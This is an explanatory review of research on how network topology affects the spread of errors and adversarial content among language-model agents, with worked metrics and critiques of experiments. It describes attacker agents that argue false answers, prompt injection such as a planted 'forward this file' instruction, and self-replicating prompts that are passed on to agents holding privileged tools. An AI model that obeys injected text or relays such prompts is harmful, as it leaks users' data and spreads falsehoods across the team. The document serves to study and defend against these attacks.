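# How Network Topology Affects the Spread of Errors and Adversarial Content Among Language-Model Agents

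## What spreads between language-model agents, and what is a network topology?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read messages, produce answers or actions, and often pass messages on. Several agents working on one task make up a multi-agent system. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, group decisions or delegated actions. The participants may all run on the same underlying model.

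The network topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Researchers draw it as a graph, with agents as nodes and channels as links. Topology matters for safety because an agent can pick up errors or adversarial content from another agent's output, and the links determine which agents' output it reads.

### Six agents and one false claim

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Six agents judge whether a factual statement is true. Five are honest, and the sixth has instructions to argue for the wrong answer. The sixth agent is the seed, the point where the false claim enters.

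The six agents can be arranged in a ring and numbered, with the attacker as agent 1. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives a reason. It then answers again after receiving a new prompt that contains the original question, its own previous response, and its neighbours' latest answers and reasons. This second step repeats for ten rounds.

In the first round, agent 2 reads a wrong answer from agent 1 and a right one from agent 3, and can still see its own right answer. It may well keep that answer. If it switches, it writes down the wrong answer with a reason in its own words. In the next round agent 3, which has no link to the attacker, reads this as the opinion of an honest colleague. The claim can travel only one link per round, so agent 4, on the far side of the ring, cannot read it before round three. If all six agents could read one another, they would all have read it in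 round one.

In the ring, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 93.86% before any messages to 78.17% after ten rounds. The honest agents also influenced the attacker. Across three of the topologies, the attacker's accuracy rose by an average of 36 points in the second round and then settled near 50%, the rate expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

### The shapes, and how to count them

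In a chain, the agents are linked in a line. A ring is a chain with its ends joined. A star has one central agent linked to all the others, which have no links among themselves. A tree branches downward from a root, like an organisation chart. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other, and in a partial mesh, each is linked to several others but not all. A modular network consists of groups with many links inside them and few between them. A hub is an agent with far more links than the rest, such as the centre of a star.

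Three quantities describe these shapes. An agent's degree is the number of links it has. Density is the share of all possible links that exist; six agents have 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible links. Clustering is how often two neighbours of an agent are also linked to each other.

In the six-agent ring, each agent has degree 2, and six of the fifteen possible links are present, giving a density of 0.4. Agent 1's neighbours, agents 2 and 6, are not linked to each other, and the same is true of every other agent's neighbours, so clustering is zero. A small modular network made of two triangles joined by a single link has seven links and a density of 0.47, only slightly higher than the ring's. But its clustering is much higher. Four of its agents have just two neighbours each, and those neighbours are linked, so each of these agents scores 1. The two agents that join the triangles have three neighbours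 each, and only one of the three pairs of neighbours is linked, so each scores 1/3. The average clustering over all six agents is 0.78.

| Six agents arranged as | Links | Density | Degree | Clustering | Greatest distance, in links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0.33 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Star | 5 | 0.33 | 1, hub 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 0.33 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
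| Two triangles, one bridge | 7 | 0.47 | 2 or 3 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Partial mesh: two groups of three, links only across groups | 9 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial mesh: two triangles, three bridges | 9 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Complete network | 15 | 1.00 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two partial meshes have the same degree and density and differ only in clustering. Clustering matters if an agent adopts a claim only after several neighbours have repeated it, because an agent in a triangle can receive the same claim from both of the others.

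Papers use the names of these shapes inconsistently. "Fully connected", "full" and sometimes "mesh" all mean the complete network. Yu and colleagues' "star" seems to be a hub whose outer agents also form a ring, which has twice as many links as a true star. They report each network's efficiency, the average over all pairs of agents of one divided by the distance between them. In a true six-agent star, five pairs are one link apart and ten pairs are two links apart, so the efficiency is (5 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667. They report 0.833, which fits a hub with a ring. Their values for the chain, the ring and the complete network match the textbook shapes.

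The direction in which messages travel also affects how errors spread. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents in a chain exchange messages with both immediate neighbours. In a pipeline, messages go only forward, so a mistake at the first step can reach every other agent, but one at the last step reaches none.

Most deployed designs resemble one of these drawings. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems that write software, are pipelines in which specialised roles handle successive stages of the work. An orchestrator that hands subtasks to workers and collects their results forms a star. A debate in which every agent reads every other agent forms a complete network. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses the star to model centralised routing and the complete network to model open deliberation. Layers of supervisors above workers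 form a tree.

A shared message board is harder to draw as a network. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents communicate through boards where every member of a channel can read each post, and the posts stay there as a temporary memory. The board therefore works like a complete network among the channel's members, with the addition of stored messages. Other systems have no fixed network. In one configuration of *Goal-Aware Identification*, a planning agent chooses the links for each task.

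### Four kinds of content

The simplest thing that spreads between agents is an honest error. It spreads whenever the receiving agent relies on it without checking, as when one agent misreads a date and the next uses that date in a calculation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines the unit of spread as a single minimal false claim. It counts an agent as having adopted the claim when the agent's output commits to it or uses it as a working premise. Repeating the claim is not enough, so an agent that quotes it to rebut it has not adopted it.

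Planted misinformation may consist of exactly the same sentence, but its source keeps pushing it. The attackers in *NetSafe* were instructed to produce new arguments whenever a neighbour disagreed. The receiver has to find the claim persuasive enough to give up its own answer, and then it spreads the claim in good faith. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "infected" for agents that answered correctly at the start and now answer wrongly, but are not under the attacker's control. The researchers let attackers act for one round, then guarded against either the attackers alone or both the attackers and the infected agents. The share of agents that had gone wrong by round three was higher when they guarded against the attackers alone, by 11% for attacks through memory and by 30% for attacks through tools.

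A harmful instruction works differently, because its effect doesn't depend on whether it is true. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone places text such as "forward this file to the following address" where an agent will read it. The agent must then treat text it was only supposed to read as an instruction to follow, a failure that Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. To carry out the instruction, the agent must also not refuse it, and must have the necessary tool or permission. An agent without that tool or permission can still do damage by relaying the text to one that has it. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider's content passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches a privileged tool.

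The last type is the self-replicating prompt, an instruction that also makes the agent pass the instruction on. It has the same requirements as a harmful instruction, but the receiver must also reproduce it in its outgoing messages, intact enough for the next agent to obey. This extra requirement can limit its spread, because an agent that summarises everything it receives will pass on a false claim but may well destroy the wording that makes a prompt copy itself. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual taxonomy without experiments, traces the problem to agents that treat received text as authoritative, and suggests looking for the same token patterns recurring along a line of agents.

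### How to measure spread

An agent can receive content without acting on it, so any measurement of spread must first separate exposure from adoption. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) separates them using four observable states: the agent has not received the false claim; has received it but not asserted it; asserts, uses or retransmits it as true; or has explicitly rejected it and still has the correction available. An agent can lose the correction and become susceptible again. The model built on these states also yields an invasion factor, the average number of further adoptions that one adopter causes early in the spread.

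For questions with an answer key, the usual measure is the accuracy of the uncorrupted agents in each round. It is objective and easy to compute, but on a multiple-choice question it does not show whether an agent's wrong answer is the seeded one. Reach does show this, because it is the share of the other agents that ever adopt the seeded content. *From Spark to Fire* tracks the share that hold such content over time, and calls it "false consensus" only when the share stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row. Bisconti and colleagues also propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents.

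Users mostly care about a system's final answer, which depends on the aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or using one designated agent's answer. For harmful instructions, the natural measure is the number of harmful tasks the agents complete, such as sending out a file.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same run. If the seed is the last agent in a pipeline, reach is zero but the final answer is wrong. If the agent that gives the final answer resists the claim, that answer is still right even when every other agent adopts the claim. With majority voting, the same error rate can also produce different scores. Suppose five honest agents each answer ten questions, and ten of their fifty answers are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If each question gets one wrong answer, the majority is right every time. If all five agents fail on the same two questions, the majority scores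 80%. If three agents are wrong on each of three questions, and the tenth wrong answer falls on another question, the majority scores 70%.

Zhou and colleagues report that two defences left nearly equal shares of agents wrong but differed widely in majority-vote accuracy. In tests on exam questions with GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% of agents were wrong after three rounds with G-Safeguard and 19.2% with Inspector. Majority-vote accuracy was 81.7% with G-Safeguard and 62.7% with Inspector.

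Nakamura and colleagues found a different mismatch, between belief and outcome, in a meeting-scheduling task. Several adversaries kept repeating one false claim about one victim, for instance that this agent was away all week. On most topologies, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries. The team's joint result changed less, plausibly because one agent's calendar affects only some of the meetings. When each adversary picked its own victim, the false claims spread less but harmed the joint result more.

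The same label can also refer to different quantities. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found 13 that compute an "attack success rate", but these 13 count different events over different populations. Rates from two of these works can be compared only if the definitions match.

### Spread or common cause?

Five of six agents may end up with the same wrong answer because one persuaded the other four, or because all five run on the same model and would have given that answer without exchanging any messages.

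The second possibility is serious even for current models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how well models infer a teammate's hidden intentions or conventions, in tasks that include the cooperative card game Hanabi. Claude Opus 5.5 misread teammates 11% of the time. If three copies of the model had made mistakes independently, all three would have misread the same teammate in about 0.15% of cases, but they did so in 9%. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini had an error rate of 32%, and all three copies failed together 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes, but most of them were common to all three copies.

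Mixing models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. This overlap is larger between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Shared evidence can also make models fail together. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama models had to determine the outcomes of real-world questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and the models often failed on the same question because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

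Researchers need a comparison run to separate contagion from common cause. They can keep the links and remove the seed, which shows what the team gets wrong without it, or keep the agents and remove the communication, which shows what the agents get wrong separately. Honest errors have no planted seed to remove, so only the second comparison is available for them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. For each question, they pair a run under a given topology with a run in which the same agents answer alone, and they treat the difference in how the agents fail together as the effect of communication. They warn that a large majority after a conversation can be weak evidence. In chains answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of agents behind the winning answer overstated how often that answer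 was right.

The choice of baseline can change the size of an effect. In the complete network of Yu and colleagues, honest agents solved 87.08% of a set of mathematics problems before any messages and 85.84% after ten rounds with one attacker, an apparent loss of about one point. Without an attacker, the complete network finished at 89.38%. Discussion alone seems to have helped, then, and the attacker's cost was closer to three and a half points. (With 113 problems in the set, that is about four problems, so the exact size deserves little weight.)

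Few evaluations compare how the same attack affects a team of agents and a single agent. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks that could in principle hit either, but only six tested a single agent. The other fifteen show that the attack succeeds against a team, but not whether a single agent would have failed in the same way.

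## When does one error multiply instead of dying out?

Comparing runs with and without messages shows whether an error spread, but only afterwards. To predict which networks will let an error grow, a designer can use the invasion factor, which is like the reproduction number for a disease. If each adopter causes 1.2 further adoptions on average, one adopter leads to about six in the tenth generation. If each causes 0.8, the expected number then is about 0.1, so the claim has usually died out.

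In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Ruiwu Niu, Xincheng Shu and Ying Zhao derive the invasion factor from a model of how agents handle a claim. They then weigh it against the reason for linking agents, which is that comparing answers can make agents right more often.

### Four states and six rates

The model tracks one false claim. Each agent is in one of the four observable states described earlier, here called unexposed, exposed, asserting and corrected. Six rates set how quickly agents move between these states.

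| Rate | Move | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | unexposed to exposed | It receives the claim from a neighbour that asserts it |
| Adoption | exposed to asserting | It starts to assert the claim, use it or pass it on |
| Early rejection | exposed to corrected | It rejects the claim before passing it on |
| Reactive correction | asserting to corrected | It rejects the claim after having asserted it |
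| Prior verification | unexposed to corrected | It checks the matter before any neighbour brings the claim |
| Correction loss | corrected to unexposed | It no longer has the evidence against the claim |

Suppose all agents behave alike and one begins to assert the claim. The number of adoptions each of its links produces depends on two quantities.

The chance of adoption, q, is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that an agent does not already hold a correction, because an agent that holds one cannot take up the claim. This equals the loss rate divided by the sum of the loss rate and the prior verification rate, so it is 1 if nobody verifies in advance. The second is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim rather than rejecting it, which equals the adoption rate divided by the sum of the adoption and early rejection rates. If agents never verify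 in advance and adopt twice as fast as they reject, q is 2/3.

The exposure per link, τ, is the rate at which an asserting agent exposes one neighbour, multiplied by the average time it keeps asserting. Faster reactive correction shortens that time, which lowers τ.

One link therefore produces q × τ adoptions on average. If every agent has the same degree, multiplying by the degree gives the invasion factor. In an uneven network the multiplier is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links:

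invasion factor = q × τ × spectral radius

The average degree can underestimate how fast an error spreads, as in a star with one hub and five outer agents. Suppose each link produces 0.4 adoptions on average. A hub that asserts the error causes 5 × 0.4 = 2 adoptions among the outer agents, and each of those causes 0.4 adoptions at the hub. The number of adopters therefore changes by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 over two generations, or √0.8 = 0.89 per generation. Multiplying 0.4 by the star's spectral radius (√5 = 2.24) gives the same 0.89, while multiplying it by the average degree (1.67) gives 0.67.

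| Six agents arranged as | Links | Spectral radius | Invasion factor at 0.4 adoptions per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 1.90 | 0.76 |
| Ring | 6 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| Two triangles, one bridge | 7 | 2.41 | 0.97 |
| Either partial mesh | 9 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Complete network | 15 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The chain, the tree and the star all have five links, but the factor rises as more of the links meet at one agent. The two partial meshes differ in clustering but have the same factor, because in this model a single exposure can be enough for an agent to adopt the error. Clustering can matter a great deal when agents wait for several neighbours to agree, a case covered in a later section.

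The formula has limits that matter for small agent teams. It treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent, so it counts links back to agents that have already adopted the claim. In a ring, each new adopter after the seed has only one neighbour that has not yet heard the claim, so no generation can have more than two new adopters, whatever the factor. The problem is worse in a one-way pipeline, where the spectral radius is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, yet a mistake at the first step can reach the last. A factor below 1 means that a claim will not keep multiplying as it circulates, but the claim can still pass once through the whole team.

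### The case for more links

A network with no links is the safest by the formula alone, so Niu, Shu and Zhao add a condition on accuracy. Each agent receives one private signal about the right answer and one signal from each neighbour. The signals are independent and have the same probability of being correct. The agent follows the majority and breaks ties with a coin toss.

If each signal is right 65% of the time, so is an agent with no neighbours. Two neighbours raise its accuracy to 72%, and four raise it to 76%. One neighbour adds nothing, because a coin flip decides when the two signals disagree. The gains shrink as the network grows denser, and reaching 90% accuracy requires 16 neighbours.

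The worked example has 32 agents and sets τ at 0.12. A network's spectral radius is never below its average degree, so if every agent has at least 16 neighbours, the radius is at least 16. Among networks that meet the accuracy target, the radius is lowest when every agent has exactly 16 neighbours, since extra links or hubs raise it. Whether the factor then stays below 1 depends on q.

If q is 1/6, each link produces 0.02 adoptions, and even the complete network, where each agent has 31 neighbours, has a factor of only 0.62. Every network is therefore safe by this criterion, and the choice depends only on accuracy. If q is 1/3, each link produces 0.04 adoptions and 25 links produce one, so the spectral radius must stay below 25. Among regular networks, those of degree 16 to 24 meet both conditions. If q is 2/3, each link produces 0.08 adoptions and 16 links produce 1.28, so no network meets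 both conditions.

Under this model, rewiring cannot help in that last case, so a designer has to change the agents, and having them verify in advance could work. Suppose they verify at the same rate at which they lose corrections. Half of them then hold a correction when the claim arrives, q falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the range from 16 to 24 opens up.

The accuracy condition is the weaker half of the argument because it assumes independent signals. Beaumaster and Schrater's results show that copies of one model can be far from independent. When neighbours make the same mistakes, extra links improve accuracy less than in the benchmark, so the minimum degree rises or the target becomes unreachable.

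The benchmark also requires each agent to be right individually after a single exchange, but many systems need only one right answer at the end. If the 32 agents in the example never communicated and a separate program took a majority vote over their answers, the result would be right about 96% of the time, and no error could spread between agents. Accuracy and containment do conflict when agents must act on their answers as they go, for instance when each writes part of the same program, but the conflict is much less clear when a vote can combine their answers.

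### Does a new link add influence or divide it?

So far, each new link has added exposure without weakening the existing links. This is a fair description of an agent that posts the same message to all its neighbours, each of whom reads it in full. But some agents have a fixed sender budget, b, which they must divide among their links. For example, an agent that can send only ten messages in total must choose which neighbours to send them to.

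Niu, Shu and Zhao prove that if each agent has a fixed sender budget b and the same probability q of adopting, the invasion factor is q × b for every topology in which each agent has someone to send to. Under these conditions, the network's density, hubs and spectral radius do not affect the invasion factor.

In the star, for example, the hub divides its budget among five outer agents, so it causes 5 × q × b/5 = q × b adoptions in total. Each outer agent uses its whole budget on the hub and also causes q × b adoptions. Every sender's column in the matrix therefore adds up to q × b. When all columns of a non-negative matrix have the same sum, that sum is its largest eigenvalue. If q × b is 0.8, every entry in the last column of the table above is 0.8.

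The same algebra applies when receivers divide their attention, a case the three researchers do not discuss. An agent that reads five messages may give each a fifth of the weight it would give to one. The rows of the matrix then have equal sums instead of the columns, and the threshold again does not depend on density.

This matters when comparing experiments on density. A team whose agents broadcast to all their neighbours would expect denser networks to be more dangerous at the start of an outbreak, while a team whose agents each talk to one partner per round would expect density to make no difference at that stage. Both could be right about their own systems. Readers can't tell which prediction applies if a paper reports only which agents are connected, and not how many messages each agent sends and reads.

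The theorem covers only whether a claim tends to multiply early on. Outbreaks can still differ in likelihood and size across topologies, as the researchers' simulations show.

### What happened in simulations and with real agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao simulated 32 agents in regular networks with seven degrees, from 8 to 30. They tested each degree with three values of q and both conventions, and ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times, for 21,000 runs. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents ever asserted the claim.

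With fixed exposure per link, adding links made outbreaks more common. At q = 1/3, raising the degree from 16 to 30 raised the invasion factor from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. At q = 2/3, the same change raised the share from 26.6% to 58.4%. Outbreaks become more common gradually as the factor passes 1. Claims with a factor below 1 occasionally spread by chance, and many with a higher factor die out because the seed agent corrects itself before persuading any others.

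With a fixed sender budget of 1.8 and q = 2/3, the invasion factor was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the degree. Networks with the same invasion factor can therefore differ almost twofold in how often a claim causes an outbreak.

These runs check the mathematics but don't show how language models behave, because the simulated agents follow the model's own rules. To test language models, the researchers used six instances of grok-4.3, a model from xAI. They wrote 36 fictional questions with two possible answers each. Every agent had a private source that supported the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The seed sent its neighbours a false report with a stated reliability of 0.80. Each agent answered once, when the claim first reached it, and only agents that gave the false answer passed the claim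 on. The team ran every question on a ring, on a partial mesh in which each agent had four neighbours, and on the complete network.

| Network | Degree | First-round adopters | Adoption per exposed neighbour | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Partial mesh | 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Complete network | 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first-round figures cover all 36 questions. Reach comes from 12 questions on which the researchers let the claim run its full course.

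The number of first-round adopters grew exactly in proportion to the degree, but this is weaker support for the formula than it looks, because the experiment's design largely determined the result. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 followed the stated reliabilities. It accepted the false report when its private source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, answered that it was unsure at 0.80, and kept the right answer at 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. Two of the six sources were rated below 0.80, and the researchers rotated the sources evenly among the agents. If the model followed the ratings, a third of exposed neighbours had to adopt the claim, so the first-round counts could have been calculated in advance.

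The test confirms that the mechanism works as described when exposure per link is fixed. As the researchers note, it does not measure how readily grok-4.3 accepts false messages when messages come without reliability scores.

In the complete network, every agent hears the claim in the first round and a third of them accept it. No one is left to persuade, so reach stops at a third even though the seed caused 1.667 adoptions. In the ring, an agent that rejects the claim also keeps it from getting to the agents behind it, which limits reach to a fifth. The formula treats q as a chance that applies anew at each exposure. If instead some agents always accept a claim and the others never do, the invasion factor can be high while reach is modest and quite predictable.

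### Attempts to measure influence between agents

The grok-4.3 experiment fixed the strength of each link by design. Attempts to test whether links between ordinary agents keep their strength as the network grows denser have produced only weak evidence so far.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured how much each of three agents influenced each of the others, though it tested preferences between styles of reasoning rather than false claims. In each of 20 rounds, one agent wrote two answers using different strategies, such as working step by step or arguing from evidence, and another agent, the evaluator, chose the better one. The writer then raised the weight of the winning strategy by 8% and cut that of the losing one by 4%. Liu defined the evaluator's influence as the size of the total change in the writer's weights. Among three copies of DeepSeek-chat with different instructions, the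 six average influences were between 0.143 and 0.304.

Liu obtained a spectral radius of 1.391 from this matrix and concluded that preferences would cascade in a complete network. But every diagonal entry is 1, to represent each agent's influence on itself, so any positive influence between the agents pushes the radius above 1. Liu concedes that the criterion is "nearly tautological". With the diagonal set to zero, the radius is 0.391, and for a mixed team of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is 0.296. Both values are below 1, the usual threshold, so influence should die out in both cases. The classification therefore does not survive this correction, although Liu maintains that it does.

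A deeper problem is that the coefficients measure how far the weights moved in any direction, and weights also move when the feedback is random. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average coefficient was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real evaluators in the mixed team, a difference well within chance (p = 0.589). In another comparison, with the DeepSeek agents, real evaluators gave the higher figure, 0.202 compared with 0.134, but with six pairs on each side this difference was not significant either (p = 0.180). Liu replies that the matrix as a whole still differs, because coin flips gave a spectral radius of about 1.19.

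Liu's contrast between topologies does not support the result either. For the chain, the reported figure is a product of three coefficients below 1, which shrinks with every step whatever the agents do. For the complete network, it is a radius that cannot fall below 1. In the one direct run of a complete network, strategies did become less varied, by 0.9% to 1.6% on a standard measure of diversity.

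A few weeks later, Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, audited this earlier work and listed the network measure as not separated from its random baseline. In new runs with DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, exchanging text made no measurable difference to the spread of outputs when all agents had the same persona. A previous run with five repetitions had suggested a threefold effect, which Liu attributes to noise. This suggests that small experiments can easily produce spurious contagion coefficients.

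*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) comes closer to the question about false claims. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. When the agents were under attack and had no defence, the "reproduction number" was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a complete network and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs hold most of the links.

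The number is the total influence an agent receives, averaged over all agents. For a ring or a complete network with equally strong links, it equals the spectral radius. This allows a rough estimate of link strength, which Jamshidi does not calculate. If agents in the ring read both neighbours, the ring's value of 0.86 implies a strength of 0.43 per link. The complete network's value of 1.13 implies 0.23 per link. If each link had stayed as strong as in the ring, the complete network would have reached 2.15. If the total influence on each agent had stayed the same, it would have remained at 0.86. The reported 1.13 is closer to 0.86, as one would expect if agents that read more messages give each of them less weight.

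I would not rely on this calculation, however, because some of the paper's other reproduction numbers are odd. Jamshidi assigns 0.34 to a single model working alone, which has no other agent to influence. For teams under no attack, the value is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. In the ring, the number was below 1, but errors still accumulated, and the share of unsupported claims grew by 18% between the first and last rounds. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because agents also make new errors in every round.

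*From Spark to Fire* also suggests that the strength of links varies with topology. In its model, an error grows if the chance that one link passes it on, multiplied by the spectral radius, exceeds the share of adopters that drop it in each round. When the model was fitted to runs with real agents, the chance per link was 0.92 in a layered system, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a decentralised network. A single value for all topologies would have been badly wrong, although the fitted values may also reflect other differences between the systems.

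The weaker links gave the decentralised network little protection. In every fit, at most 2.5% of adopters dropped the error in a given round, so almost any network with two-way links would be above the threshold. By the end of the fitted run, the error had reached 98% of the agents in the decentralised network and 92% in the layered system.

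## Do more links carry misinformation further?

In theory, denser networks should spread false claims more easily if each new link adds exposure, but density should hardly matter if agents divide their attention among the messages they read. Yu and colleagues tested this with six GPT-4o-mini agents, including one attacker that argued for wrong answers. Links from the attacker did harm, while links among honest agents mostly helped. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that more connected networks are less safe.

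### One attacker in five layouts

Besides the ring described earlier, the researchers tested a chain, a binary tree, a complete network and a "star", which was apparently a hub with a ring. The agents judged 153 true-or-false statements generated by GPT-4o and answered 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 113 school mathematics problems from existing test sets. Honest agents had to consider every neighbour's view and change their answer if they found the reasoning valid.

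One transcript, from a complete network with two attackers, shows how an honest agent comes to accept an attacker's wrong answer. The statement was that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker called this false because it leaves out that energy can change form. The honest agent disagreed at first but had switched by its fourth answer, and by the tenth it wrote that "the reference answer of 'False' is correct". Honest agents had no reference answer, and the phrase comes from the attackers' private instructions, so in this case the wording proves that the error spread from one agent to another.

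The table gives the honest agents' accuracy at the end of the run, in per cent, with no attacker, one attacker and two attackers.

| Layout | Facts (0 / 1 / 2 attackers) | Commonsense (0 / 1 / 2) | Mathematics (0 / 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68 / 84.18 / 81.37 | 65.75 / 65.35 / 63.58 | 87.61 / 83.72 / 82.74 |
| Ring | 91.83 / 78.17 / 71.73 | 64.30 / 61.42 / 55.31 | 88.79 / 83.89 / 79.65 |
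| Binary tree | 92.59 / 75.03 / 63.40 | 62.86 / 57.48 / 42.13 | 87.61 / 83.01 / 68.14 |
| Hub with ring ("star") | 92.92 / 66.80 / 57.03 | 66.67 / 53.54 / 38.98 | 89.38 / 84.78 / 73.23 |
| Complete network | 93.46 / 80.39 / 58.50 | 63.78 / 58.27 / 40.87 | 89.38 / 85.84 / 73.45 |

With one attacker, the chain did best on facts and the hub with ring did worst, which fits the conclusion of Yu and colleagues. The complete network does not fit it. It has the most links (15) but finished ahead of the ring, the tree and the hub with ring on facts, third on commonsense and first on mathematics. Three other layouts make the pattern even less clear. On facts, a layered network of six agents finished at 85.23% and a grid of nine at 85.57%, both slightly above the chain, while a six-agent star with two centres finished at 81.18%.

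Yu and colleagues also checked whether a network's efficiency, their measure of how closely connected it is, predicts its accuracy. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was −0.20 on facts, −0.40 on commonsense and +0.80 on mathematics, with an average close to zero.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret, such as the gap on facts between the ring and the complete network, which is 17 answers out of 765. The researchers describe their figures as averages of three runs, but every accuracy in the one-attacker results on facts equals a whole number of answers out of 765, the total for a single run. If the three runs differed, their averages would rarely be whole numbers of answers in all fifty entries, so the figures may be as noisy as those from a single run. The gap of 17 percentage points between the chain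 and the hub with ring is much less likely to be due to chance.

The type of question mattered as well. Averaged over the five layouts, one attacker cut accuracy by 18.2% of its starting value on facts, 7.4% on commonsense and 3.2% on mathematics. A plausible reason is that an agent can check a calculation step by step, while a confident argument about a fact gives it little to check. (Attempts to spread bias or harmful content, which a later section covers, mostly failed.)

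Claude 3 Haiku, another old model, did far worse on facts. Its honest agents started with accuracy between 76% and 80%, and finished at 28.57% in the chain, 20.02% in the tree, 18.87% in the complete network, 15.09% in the ring and 9.43% in the hub with ring. Guessing would give 50%, so these agents had adopted the attacker's answers. The choice of model mattered more than the layout, since Haiku's best result is far below GPT-4o-mini's worst. More links did speed up the spread, although the ring ended with lower accuracy than the complete network. By the third of ten turns, accuracy had fallen to 35.09% in the complete network, compared with 58.11% in the ring and 72.24% in the chain.

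### Where the attacker sat

The five layouts differ both in their number of links and in the attacker's position, which is at the edge of some and at the centre of others. Yu and colleagues report the attacker's eigenvector centrality for each layout, which is enough to work out its position. This measure scores each agent in proportion to the sum of its neighbours' scores, with all scores scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

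In a hub with a ring, let the hub score h and each of the five outer agents score r. The hub's neighbours are the five outer agents. An outer agent's neighbours are the hub and two others on the ring. If λ is the spectral radius, then

λh = 5r and λr = h + 2r

These equations give λ = 1 + √6 = 3.45 and h = 1.45r. After scaling, the hub scores 0.544 and each outer agent 0.375. The attacker's reported score is 0.544, so the attacker was at the hub. The hub would score 0.707 in a true star, which is further evidence that the outer agents were linked to one another.

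The same method locates the attacker in the chain and the tree. In the chain, the reported 0.232 matches an agent at the end, since the next agent along would score 0.418. In the tree, the reported 0.512 matches the root, since its two children would score 0.602 and 0.372. In a ring or a complete network, all positions are equivalent.

The labels in a separate experiment on commonsense questions confirm these positions, placing the original attacker at the chain's first node, the tree's root and the star's centre. The ring around the hub is still a reconstruction, but a second published number supports it. Yu and colleagues count the shortest paths on which the attacker is the sender or a relay, then divide by the number of ordered pairs of agents. A hub with a ring gives 15/30 = 0.500, the value they report, while a star without the ring gives 25/30 = 0.833.

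The attacker's centrality predicted the results well. On facts and on commonsense, accuracy was lower where the attacker was more central, with a Kendall's tau of −0.90 in both cases. (Tau isn't −1 because the ring and the complete network tie on centrality.) A good measure of danger should fall as accuracy rises, but Yu and colleagues count the minus sign as a failure. They prefer their own measure, based on attack paths, and report its correlations as positive even though higher values also went with lower accuracy. If the signs are treated the same way for both measures, the correlation averages 0.57 for centrality and 0.37 for the path measure over the three sets of questions.

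### Exposure and dilution

A central attacker reaches more agents directly, but how much it sways each one may depend on which other agents that agent can consult. The next table separates exposure, the number of honest agents that receive messages directly from the attacker, from dilution by honest peers. The fourth column shows the attacker's share of each honest agent's peers, averaged over all five honest agents, with zero for those that receive no messages from it. The last column shows the difference on facts between runs without an attacker and runs with one.

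| Layout and attacker's position | Honest agents that hear the attacker | Attacker's share of their peers | Average share | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, end | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Ring, anywhere | 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 13.7 |
| Binary tree, root | 2 | 1 of 3 and 1 of 2 | 0.17 | 17.6 |
| Hub with ring, hub | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 26.1 |
| Complete network, anywhere | 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 13.1 |

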